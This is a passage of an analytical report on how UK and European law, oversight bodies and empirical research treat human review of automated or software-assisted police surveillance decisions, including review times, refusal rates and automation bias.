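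The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this. Its replacement sections in the Data Protection Act 2018 came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Police can now take such decisions without specific legal authority if they have safeguards in place. Where a decision uses sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, police still need either a law that requires or authorises the decision, or explicit consent to all the processing behind it. A system that ordered an adverse step automatically after matching a face would therefore need a legal basis of its own.

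The safeguards must let the person:

- receive information about the decision;
- make representations about it;
- obtain human intervention;
- contest it.

These safeguards are of little use to a drug dealer who does not know that a surveillance team is following him. The Act also exempts police from providing them where this is necessary for one of five reasons, which include avoiding prejudice to the detection of crime and protecting national security. Police must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. These reasons apply widely in covert policing, since telling the target would prejudice almost any operation, although the British government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, describes them as "certain, limited".

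Under this exemption, a machine could decide first and a person could check afterwards. The relaxed rules make no difference to following the dealer, because section 28 still requires the superintendent's belief before the team sets out. They matter more for activities that the surveillance Act does not cover, such as mapping a suspect's past movements with Nectar. A force that let software decide whose movements to map would have to comply with data protection and human rights law, but no statute would require a named officer to form a belief first. Armed deployment also has no equivalent of section 28, because the commander's authority comes mainly from police codes and guidance.

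### What counts as human involvement

Under the 2025 changes, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act does not define the term further. Ministers can make regulations specifying when involvement does or does not count as meaningful, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to raise the standard, for instance by ruling that involvement is not meaningful if the person did not open the file, or to lower it by declaring that a quick confirmation is enough.

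The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has gone further in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A human involved in a decision should:

- review it at a point when the review can change the outcome;
- be able to influence the result;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
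- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part. The superintendent who trusts a recommendation and signs would probably fall short of this standard, despite holding the belief that the surveillance Act requires.

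Police cannot simply adopt the list as their own rules, because ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers the general data protection regime and directs police to a separate guide. The general guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026).

The ICO's guide for police, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, predates the new law and is under review. It already rules out a "token review" and requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision to analyse all the available input and output data carefully. It also describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. A June 2026 update to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) confirmed that all the data protection changes are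 now in force, so the police guide describes rules that have since changed.

Nobody appears to have tested whether an authorisation for directed surveillance is a "significant decision" under these rules. There is a good argument that it is, because it gives legal cover to an intrusion on a particular person's privacy, and the surveillance may lead to prosecution. The counter-argument is that the authorisation itself does not change the person's legal position, and that any harm comes from later decisions to arrest or charge. On that view, the rules would apply only to those later decisions.

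### When a score becomes the decision

A person can sign every decision even when a score effectively determines the outcome. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, considered this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for the data behind her score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it worked, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

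The court applied Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions outside law enforcement. It split the article into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

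The court concluded that the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would fall into a legal gap, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes the test as whether clients give the score a "determining role".

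The Metropolitan Police plans to rate intelligence results red, amber or green. If superintendents nearly always authorised surveillance of people rated red and refused it for people rated green, a court following SCHUFA could treat the rating as the decision. The same might be true if they signed whatever a drafting tool recommended.

The analogy has limits. The ruling concerns the general regulation, though Article 11 of the police directive uses similar language. It also involved a separate company, whereas a police force that both produces and uses a score can't so easily blame someone else. The ruling gives no threshold. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that the court relied heavily on the German court's description of what banks did. In a police case, somebody would first have to establish how often officers depart from the score, which requires records of refusals as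 well as approvals.

British courts can take account of the ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. They have a similar tool in the duty to consider how far a decision was reached through profiling. This prevents a force from relying on a signature alone, though it doesn't make the score a decision in its own right.

### How little a human reviewer may do

European courts have faced the same question in cases where a judge reviews applications without software. They have ruled on who must review an application, what powers the reviewer needs, and how much evidence the approval must contain that the reviewer considered the application.

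In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the CJEU considered an Estonian theft case in which a prosecutor had allowed investigators to obtain phone records. It held that, except in justified urgent cases, a court or independent administrative body must approve access to such data beforehand. The reviewer must be neutral towards both sides and separate from the authority that wants the data. The prosecutor did not qualify, because the prosecutor's office directed the investigation and could later bring the case to trial. Later review by the trial court could not make up for the lack of independent prior approval.

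The same court's 2016 ruling in a case involving a British MP had already pushed Britain to move most decisions about communications data out of police forces. That is largely why IPCO's staff decide whether police can get the dealer's phone records, while the force itself decides whether to follow him. The *Prokuratuur* requirement would also be hard for software to meet, because a system that a police force buys, configures and can switch off is hardly separate from the force, however consistent its decisions are.

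In 2024, in a case about the theft of two mobile phones, the court added that the reviewer must be able to refuse or restrict access to telephone records (Agence Europe, *Judges must be entitled to refuse or restrict access to telephone records*). A reviewer who can only confirm that a form is complete does not meet that standard.

The European Court of Human Rights, which still binds Britain, has criticised judges who approve surveillance in standard phrases. In *Dragojević v Croatia* (2015), an investigating judge had authorised tapping a suspected drug trafficker's phone. The orders referred to the prosecutor's request and repeated the statutory formula that other methods would not work or would be very difficult, without explaining why in this case. Croatian law required the orders to give reasons, but the Croatian courts accepted reasons that the courts themselves supplied later. The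 Strasbourg court found a breach of the right to private life, because justifying surveillance afterwards defeats the purpose of checking beforehand. It did not find that using the recordings made the trial unfair.

In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v Bulgaria* (2022), two lawyers and two campaign groups challenged a whole surveillance system, arguing that anyone in Bulgaria could become a target without proper protection. The court found that Bulgarian judges often issued warrants with generic reasons, and doubted that they had properly considered whether the surveillance was justified. In its view, written reasons, even brief ones, are the way to make sure that the judge has examined the file and thought about the intrusion.

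A year later, the CJEU took a more lenient view of similar Bulgarian paperwork. In 2017 prosecutors had applied seven times to tap the phones of four people suspected of serious crimes, and the president of Bulgaria's Specialised Criminal Court had granted each application on the day it arrived. The judgment in *HYA and Others* describes the approvals as copies of a template intended for every possible case. The applications were detailed, but the only specific information in the approvals was how long the tapping could last. They did not name the suspect, the phone number or the offence.

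The CJEU's *A decision authorising telephone tapping need not contain individualised reasons* (2023) allows a judge who has examined a detailed application and found it justified to approve it by signing a standard text. The signature endorses the reasons in the application. A reader must be able to deduce those reasons "easily and unambiguously" from the application and the approval together. The suspect and any court reviewing the approval must later be able to see the application.

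The two European courts use reasons for different purposes. In *HYA* the reasons mainly help the suspect understand and challenge the surveillance, so it matters little which document contains them. In *Ekimdzhiev* they also serve as evidence that the judge thought about the application, and a template provides almost no such evidence. Meinhard Schröder points out in *Pre-drafted template text as statement of reasons* that without a statement of reasons, officials may not properly consider the relevant factors before deciding. The court in *HYA* assumed that the judge had examined the applications, but the judge approved all seven on the day they arrived, which is equally consistent with a quick skim.

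Software makes this assumption riskier. If a language model drafts a detailed application and a reviewer approves it with a standard sentence, the file will contain clear, specific reasons that meet the *HYA* condition, even if neither the applicant nor the reviewer worked them out. Detailed applications used to be some evidence that a person had spent time on the case. A short note in the reviewer's own words would be an easy precaution for a force that wants to rely on *HYA*, particularly since the Strasbourg court accepts brief reasons.

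### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules on approvals for one kind of surveillance, the use of faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. The Act does not apply to British police at home. It distinguishes live identification in public places from later searches, such as checking a face from recorded footage against a database.

| | Live identification in public places | Later searches for a suspect or convicted person |
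|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Finding certain victims and missing people; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; locating suspects in listed serious crimes | Investigating a specific criminal offence |
| Who approves | A court or independent administrative authority | A court or administrative authority, subject to judicial review |
| When | Before use; in urgent cases, police must ask within 24 hours | Before use, or within 48 hours |
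| If the reviewer refuses | Police stop and delete the data and results | Police stop and delete the linked personal data |

Under the AI Act, live identification is illegal for police unless their own country has passed a law to allow it. A reviewer outside the police must be satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. In England and Wales, by contrast, a police superintendent can authorise live facial recognition.

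Police do not need this approval when a later search is for the initial identification of a potential suspect, if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They could therefore identify a face on a shop's camera after a robbery without approval. The Act's wording also does not require the administrative authority for later searches to be independent, though other EU law may. For both kinds of identification, police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

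Article 14 sets the general standard for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable these people to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without checking it enough. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

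For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is one of the few legal rules that specify how many people must check a machine's output. But EU or national law can exempt police from it if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where mistakes are most serious.

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that police use to profile people during investigations or to assess the reliability of evidence, and tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. It does not mention software that drafts or routes surveillance applications. Systems that perform a narrow procedural task can be exempt from the high-risk rules, unless they profile people. A program that forwards an application to the right superintendent would probably be exempt, but one that gave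 the suspect a risk rating probably would not.

The rules on live identification have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules, including Article 14 and the approval requirement for later searches, were due to follow on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for police systems. In the meantime, searches of recorded footage remain subject to national law and to the police directive's limits on biometric data and solely automated decisions.

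## Does faster approval mean weaker scrutiny?

The surveillance Act sets no minimum reading time, so only evidence can show whether faster approval weakens scrutiny. Most of the public evidence comes from the British office that decides on requests for communications data and from the electronic warrant system in the US state of Utah.

### What speed can add and take away

Some applications concern people in immediate danger. If someone rings 999, says they are suicidal and hangs up, the police may need the phone company's records to find them. In 2024, public authorities reported 54,303 authorisations for communications data to prevent death or injury, nearly one in six of the total, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). In one such emergency, someone wrote down a digit of the caller's number wrongly, and officers went to the home of an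 unconnected person in another force's area. IPCO found no sign that the resulting delay had caused the caller greater harm. It attributes most communications data errors to people mixing up a digit or letter, and software that copied the number straight from the call log would avoid many of them.

Speed can also bring more cases under review. According to *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), Utah built its electronic system after the state's Supreme Court accepted a warrantless search for blood-alcohol evidence, which would have disappeared while an officer took a paper application to a judge in person. Once a judge can answer on a phone within minutes, the police can no longer use that delay to justify searching without a warrant. The same reasoning applies to Britain's urgent route, which accounted for 499 of the 5,814 directed surveillance authorisations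 outside the intelligence agencies in 2024. A quicker ordinary route would leave fewer cases that needed the urgent one.

Less clerical work could give reviewers more time to think. If a bot does prepare Bedfordshire's requests in one minute instead of four hours, some of the time saved could go into checking the intelligence. Electronic systems also leave a fuller log than paper forms, which rarely show how long a judge spent reading. Utah's system records, to the second, when an officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides.

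The main argument against speed is that officers will submit more applications if each one takes less effort to prepare. An officer who must spend half a day on the paperwork will apply only when the case seems worth it. That effort also deters some good applications, so reducing it has some benefit. But unless the number of reviewers grows as fast as the number of applications, each application gets less time.

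Time pressure may also change how people decide. A study by de Figueiredo and others found that American judges decided faster and appeared to make more mistakes when a deadline was approaching. A later unpublished paper by Jonathan Petkun confirmed the effect on speed, but its results on mistakes were mixed.

### Phone records in Britain

Until 2019, police forces approved most of their own requests for communications data. That year an independent body, the Office for Communications Data Authorisations (part of IPCO since March 2024), took over these decisions and worked to response-time targets. Between April and December 2019 it made 71,208 decisions and declined to authorise 7,520 applications, or 10.6%. The police and other authorities still praised its speed, so an outside reviewer could work quickly while turning applications back. These figures don't show whether it was stricter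 than the forces it replaced, because that comparison would need the forces' own refusal rate on similar applications.

The workload has grown every year since, as IPCO's internal figures show.

| Year | Applications | Returned for rework | Rejected outright | Share of decisions that were not approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 226,383 | 23,596 | 244 | 10.7% |
| 2021 | 245,272 | 20,244 | 282 | 8.5% |
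| 2022 | 270,842 | 21,529 | 100 | 8.1% |
| 2023 | 301,957 | 22,688 | 117 | 7.7% |
| 2024 | 329,098 | 29,129 | 65 | 9.1% |

Applications rose by 45% in four years on these figures, although IPCO's own summary gives 31.5%, which does not match its yearly totals. The refusal rate depends on whether returned applications count as refusals. IPCO sent back 9.1% of the applications it decided in 2024, but it rejected only 65 of 320,539 outright, or about one in 5,000. Applicants can correct a returned application and resubmit it.

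The reasons for returning applications suggest that reviewers do more than check forms. In 2024 the most common reason was failure to show necessity, at 18% of the reasons given, followed by proportionality at 12%. Wrong or unclear dates and times accounted for 10%, and inaccuracy for 8%.

The number of returns does not show that every application is scrutinised, although IPCO describes it as an illustration of the scrutiny each one receives. A return is good evidence that somebody read that application closely, but it does not show how closely anybody read the 291,345 applications that IPCO authorised.

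The trend is also hard to interpret. Between 2020 and 2023 the share of applications that reviewers returned fell from 10.7% to 7.7%, while the number of applications rose by a third. IPCO thinks the quality of applications has generally improved, and it regularly tells forces why it returns them, which should help. But the share would also fall if reviewers had less time for each application. The rise to 9.1% in 2024 is mild evidence against that explanation, because applications increased again that year. IPCO attributes the rise at least partly to more complex requests and a wider definition of communications data. Figures on how long its staff spend reading applications would help to settle the matter, but the published service levels cover only how soon staff must respond.

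### The fast lane

The Commissioner sets those service levels, and the applicant chooses the grade. The authorisations team should decide a Priority 2 application, the most urgent kind it handles, within six working hours. It has until the end of the next working day for Priority 3 and the end of the sixth working day for Priority 4.

Priority 2 is meant for urgent operational needs. Its share of applications more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%. The increase strained the team and delayed routine applications. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade, in some cases breaching the code of practice on communications data.

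Detectives have an incentive to mark ordinary requests as urgent because they get an answer sooner, but this delays other people's applications. After IPCO raised the problem with public authorities and the National Police Chiefs' Council, the share of requests marked urgent fell to 18% by November 2024. Over the same year, Priority 3 requests rose from 27% to 32% of the total, while Priority 4 stayed at about half, so many applicants seem to have moved their requests down by only one grade.

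The Home Secretary also cut IPCO's budget by about 4%, to £15.31 million for 2025/26, while IPCO expected communications data applications to grow by another 8–9% in 2025. On those figures, the budget per application would fall by 11–12% before inflation, though the budget also pays for inspections and the Judicial Commissioners.

IPCO has looked for savings in better computer systems, remote inspections and fewer judges. In October 2024 it went from 15 Judicial Commissioners working 90 days a year each to 13 working 80 days, which cut the available days by 23%. It says the cut did not reduce the service for authorisations. In late 2024 it also began to explore AI tools for its own work, and it has said it will not let them make decisions.

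IPCO has warned that further cuts would probably force it to change its service. It could inspect public authorities less often or less deeply, which it accepts would weaken oversight. It could also take longer over communications data requests, since the response times are not statutory and the Commissioner can change them. IPCO expects slower decisions to delay investigations and harm victims of crime. When it submitted its report in July 2025, it did not know its funding for the following years.

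Staff could also absorb a cut by reading each application faster to keep to the response times, an option IPCO does not list. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but it would be the hardest change to notice, because a police force can tell immediately when an answer is late but cannot see how carefully staff read the request.

### Three minutes in Utah

Utah is one of the few places where outsiders can see how long reviewers take. A police officer there fills in an affidavit template and submits it, and the system alerts the on-call judge by email, pager or text message. It times the review from when the judge opens the document until the judge approves or denies the application, or the officer withdraws it.

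De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained review times for about 33,500 applications, which 119 judges handled between March 2017 and January 2020. The median was 3 minutes and 3 seconds for all reviews and 2 minutes and 50 seconds for approvals. One approval in ten took less than 57 seconds. Judges approved 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew.

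The median affidavit among the approved warrants had 979 words, which would take about four minutes to read at the average adult speed for non-fiction of about 238 words a minute, though judges probably read faster. The facts of the case take up about half the text, with a median of 465 words, or about two minutes' reading. A typical judge therefore had time to read the facts once at that pace, with less than a minute left to weigh them and issue the warrant.

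The correlation between an affidavit's length and its review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, although longer affidavits should take longer to read. After accounting for the type of warrant, the judge and the time of day, the researchers found that 600 extra words went with about one extra minute of review, which is roughly the speed at which people scan a text for particular words.

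Judges and lawyers who saw early results suggested innocent explanations, and the researchers tested several of them:

- Drink-driving warrants are short and formulaic, and judges approved them in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds. Without them the median for approvals rose by only 21 seconds.
- Officers often submit nearly identical affidavits, for example for several members of one gang. Removing the near-duplicates made the median slightly shorter.
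- A judge may need only a moment to check a corrected application. Counting only first submissions added three seconds to the median approval.

Denials took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals. The researchers think judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. Part of the difference may be the time judges take to enter a reason, which they must do when they deny an application.

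The team also read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. Most were sound, but several had little or no basis. In one, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would prove. Among 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, one used nearly 2,700 words of dense facts to justify entering at night without knocking, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds. Another, approved in 39 seconds, allowed officers to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without saying whose it was. The mistake was probably harmless, but as written the warrant covered anyone's matching phone.

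Hasty approval can have serious consequences. In 2020, police shot Breonna Taylor dead while carrying out a search warrant at her home in Louisville, Kentucky. According to press reports, the judge who approved the warrant signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. It let officers enter without knocking, although the affidavit contained little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence.

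None of this shows that software made Utah's judges read less, because the electronic system started in 2008 and the timing data begin only in 2017. Judges were already quick when officers brought them paper applications. In 1985, long before electronic warrants, Richard Van Duizend and others published observations of 84 warrant proceedings, which had a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

The number of applications officers submitted did rise, from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019. The researchers suspect that the electronic system contributed by making it easier to apply, as did the growth of digital evidence and of the phone and internet companies that hold it. Utah's on-call judges must fit these applications around arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, whereas IPCO's authorising staff specialise in communications data and start with a six-week induction.

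The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods. Some judges had said that the software threw them out mid-review, which could have restarted the clock and made reviews look shorter. The researchers found no sign of this, but admitted that their version of the data would probably not reveal it. The clock can also make reviews look longer, because it keeps running while a judge takes a call or edits the warrant.

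More importantly, Utah deletes denied applications, so nobody could check whether the judges had turned down the right ones, and there is no agreed standard for how long a review should take. The study covers one state, and its data stop in January 2020. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell nevertheless thinks the same shortcomings are likely in other states. That is plausible, since at least 45 states were using electronic warrants to some extent by 2018, but few of them record the times needed to test it.

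### What a refusal rate near zero shows

Judicial Commissioners refuse even less often than Utah's judges. In 2024 they refused 13 (0.2%) of the 7,215 warrants and other requests submitted for their approval. They refused none of the 515 applications for intrusive surveillance, such as a microphone in the dealer's car. They asked applicants for clarification in 93 cases, and in most of these the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request.

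Part of the explanation is that the Commissioners review an application only after a chief constable or a minister has approved it. Lawyers and specialist staff have often worked on it by then. The Commissioners also review the approver's conclusions by the standards of judicial review, which is less demanding than making the decision afresh.

A count of final refusals can also miss a lot of scrutiny. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists in the United States, denied none of the government's applications for electronic surveillance in 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that between July and September 2013 the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it. The government's yearly statistics counted only final applications,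 after any such changes had been made.

A low refusal rate can come from careful applicants, who learn what reviewers want and don't submit hopeless requests, or from reviewers who barely read the applications. The refusal rate for first attempts is no better a guide to scrutiny. In Utah, where the median review took three minutes, judges denied or officers withdrew about 10% of first submissions. IPCO, a specialist British office, turns back a similar share, about 9% of the applications it decides. Neither figure measures how many bad applications were approved.

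Other evidence can separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If applicants are careful | If reviewers are careless |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each application | Grows with its length and difficulty | Hardly varies |
| Refusal rates of different reviewers with similar work | Close together | Far apart, unless all are equally careless |
| A second reading of randomly chosen approvals | Finds few faults | Finds many |
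| Results of the approved operations | Usually match what the applicant expected | Often do not |
| Deliberately faulty applications placed in the queue | Reviewers catch most of them | Reviewers miss most of them |

Utah's judges look careless by the first test, and at least some do by the second. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80%, and the slowest took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Officers told the researchers that they knew which judges to avoid and sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. Strict judges may therefore receive fewer doubtful cases, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from the overall rate. The second reading found a modest number of bad warrants. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges probably stop the worst applications and miss subtler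 faults, which fits all three results.

There is less evidence in Britain. IPCO's inspectors examine how authorities use their powers and mostly report good compliance, but since the merger they have worked for the same organisation as the staff who approve requests for communications data. A second review by people outside IPCO would be stronger evidence. For decisions like the superintendent's on whether to follow the dealer, even the refusal rate is missing. IPCO reports that law enforcement bodies authorised directed surveillance 5,154 times in 2024, but not how many applications their authorising officers refused.

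### A worked example

An invented example shows how much reading time could matter. Suppose 15 people each review applications for eight hours a day, and the team divides its 7,200 minutes equally between applications. Each application gets twelve minutes if 600 arrive in a day, and six minutes if 1,200 arrive. Suppose also that 5% of applications contain a serious fault, and that a reviewer's chance of spotting it within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/8). The reviewer then finds 53% of faults in six minutes and 78% in twelve. Each extra minute adds a little less than the one before.

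| Applications a day | Minutes for each | Faulty | Faults caught | Faults missed | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 30 | 23 | 7 | 3.9% |
| 900 | 8 | 45 | 28 | 17 | 3.2% |
| 1,200 | 6 | 60 | 32 | 28 | 2.6% |

The volumes are realistic, since IPCO received about 620 communications data applications a day in 2020 and 900 a day in 2024, counting weekends. Everything else is made up, including the fault rate and how fast reviewers find faults.

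Doubling the applications roughly quadruples the faults that reviewers miss, because there are twice as many faults and reviewers are about twice as likely to miss each one. Refusals still rise from 23 to 32 a day, so a manager who counted them would think the team had become stricter.

To bring missed faults back down to 7 a day at the higher volume, the team would need about 17.5 minutes for each application, and so nearly three times as many reviewers. Otherwise the fault rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.2%. The refusal rate would then be about 0.6%, which would be a good sign because fewer applications would be faulty.

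By the same formula, two teams can have identical refusal rates but miss very different numbers of faulty applications. Suppose both handle 600 applications a day and refuse 1% of them. In the first team, 5% of applications are faulty and each one is read for less than two minutes. The team catches 6 faulty applications and misses 24. In the second, 1.3% are faulty and each one is read for twelve minutes. That team also catches 6, but misses only about 2.

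Real reviewers would do better than in this example if they spent less time on simple requests and more on intrusive ones, or if most faults were obvious at a glance. But some faults do not show in the file, so extra reading time would not reveal them. The example also ignores fatigue and the effect of a growing queue.

The 1.2% figure is a demanding target for software that prepares applications. Checks on dates, phone numbers and missing fields could remove many clerical faults. But necessity and proportionality made up 30% of IPCO's reasons for returning applications in 2024, and software that fills in forms does not fix a weak case for intrusion. If 30% of the faults in the invented example were of these two kinds and software removed all the others, the fault rate would fall to 1.5%, and reviewers would still miss about 9 faults a day. That is close to the target, but it assumes that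 reviewers remain as alert as before. If automation bias leads them to check a machine's work less closely than a colleague's, they will need more than six minutes to find the same faults.

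## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Software that prepares applications makes review safer only if reviewers still notice its errors. The evidence suggests that people notice some and miss many, and do best when they can compare the machine's output with information of their own, which a superintendent often lacks. Psychologists have studied the problem for decades, mostly among pilots and doctors. Experiments on police officers and other officials are more recent, and no published experiment has tested how authorising officers judge surveillance applications.

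### Missing errors and following bad advice

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission, a distinction that Green (2022) applies to government decisions in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. A reviewer makes an omission error by failing to act because the system raised no alert, and a commission error by following the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

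Suppose software checks a detective's application and reports no missing fields or inconsistent dates. The superintendent makes an omission error by assuming the application is in order and not asking who supplied the tip, which came from a rival dealer. Now suppose the software rates the suspect high-risk because it has merged his record with that of a violent man of the same name. The superintendent makes a commission error by signing even though the convictions don't fit the date of birth on the application. An inspector would find the omission error harder to trace because the file contains no bad advice from the software.

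Reviews from 2010 and 2012 established most of what researchers know about the older systems. Parasuraman and Manzey, who covered aviation, medicine and the military, attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. People with several things to do spend less effort on whatever a machine seems to be handling. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the review as finding that people are most likely to skip an independent check under heavy mental load. Training helps somewhat, but Green cites evidence that the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. Automating part of a job can also make people worse at the rest. A superintendent who has read only machine-made summaries for two years may be out of practice at reading raw intelligence.

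### Ability and willingness to refuse

A reviewer who refuses few applications may be bad at spotting faults, or may spot them and sign anyway. Signal detection theory separates these explanations using the hit rate *H*, which is the share of bad applications the reviewer refuses, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of good applications the reviewer refuses.

The theory assumes that each application leaves the reviewer with an impression of how doubtful it is. Impressions of good applications form a bell curve around a low value, and impressions of bad ones form a bell curve around a higher value. The curves overlap, and the reviewer refuses everything above some cut-off. The distance between the curves, *d′*, measures how well the reviewer tells good from bad. The position of the cut-off, *c*, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to refuse:

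- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the mean of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a *d′* of zero is guessing. A *c* above zero means the reviewer leans towards approval.

The table shows three invented reviewers who each receive 1,000 applications, of which 50 are bad.

| Reviewer | *d′* | *c* | Bad applications refused | Good applications refused | Refusal rate |
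|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and strict | 1.68 | 0 | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 23% |
| Able but reluctant | 1.68 | 1 | 22 of 50 | 31 of 950 | 5.3% |
| Guessing | 0 | 1.62 | 3 of 50 | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |

The reluctant reviewer and the guesser have the same refusal rate, but the reluctant reviewer may need a chief constable who will back a refusal, while the guesser needs more time, training or information. IPCO's figures on returned applications cannot show which problem a reviewer has.

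Advice from a machine can affect both the reviewer's cut-off and *d′*. A green label may move the cut-off towards approval without hiding any evidence. A summary that omits the rival dealer lowers *d′* because the reviewer no longer has that clue.

Good software can also make a sensible reviewer less suspicious. The best cut-off depends on how common bad applications are and how much each kind of mistake costs:

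*c* = (1/*d′*) × ln [(good applications ÷ bad applications) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval)]

Suppose a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If 5% of applications are bad, the able reviewer's best cut-off stops 68% of them. If software brings the share of bad applications down to 1.2%, the same reviewer's best cut-off stops only 34%. The number of bad applications falls by three quarters, but the number of them that the reviewer approves only halves, from 16 to 8 in every thousand applications.

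A reviewer who checks reliable software less strictly may be acting reasonably. But reviewers learn how reliable the software is largely from the faults they catch, so someone who trusts it too much will catch few faults and take that as evidence that the trust was justified.

### Experiments with police and officials

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports the experiment closest to this subject. In 2021 the researchers recruited 124 Dutch police officers through four local departments. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

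The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place police would instinctively choose. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect a fast car to head for the motorway. The system's advice sometimes matched that instinct and sometimes contradicted it, and some officers also received a short explanation of the advice. The researchers analysed 294 responses.

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their instinct. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust was about 5.3 for matching advice, 4.7 for contrary advice without an explanation, and 5.0 for contrary advice with one. The effect of explanations was not statistically significant. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, though this result only just reached significance.

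Selten and colleagues conclude that police do not blindly trust AI and are prone to confirmation bias, a preference for information that supports what one already thinks. Their results only partly support this. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment could not measure whether officers caught mistakes. An experienced officer also has good reason to trust advice more when it matches their experience. And officers still scored contrary advice above the middle of the scale, which does not show much resistance.

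The researchers also dropped a group that had received no recommendation, because it did not bear on their hypotheses, so the published analysis doesn't show how much the advice changed officers' decisions. They point out that automation bias mostly appears where people have used a very reliable system for a long time, whereas these officers used an unfamiliar one for three short scenarios.

In three experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose work Selten and colleagues build on, gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. People followed the prediction no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. By this narrow definition, people who follow bad advice equally from both sources show no automation bias.

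In the second experiment, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it in the third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, people may do well in an experiment partly because of recent news.

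*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and members of the public. The combined explanations made the retired officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions. None of the explanations helped people trust the system to the right degree. Green cites earlier studies in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations, even wrong ones.

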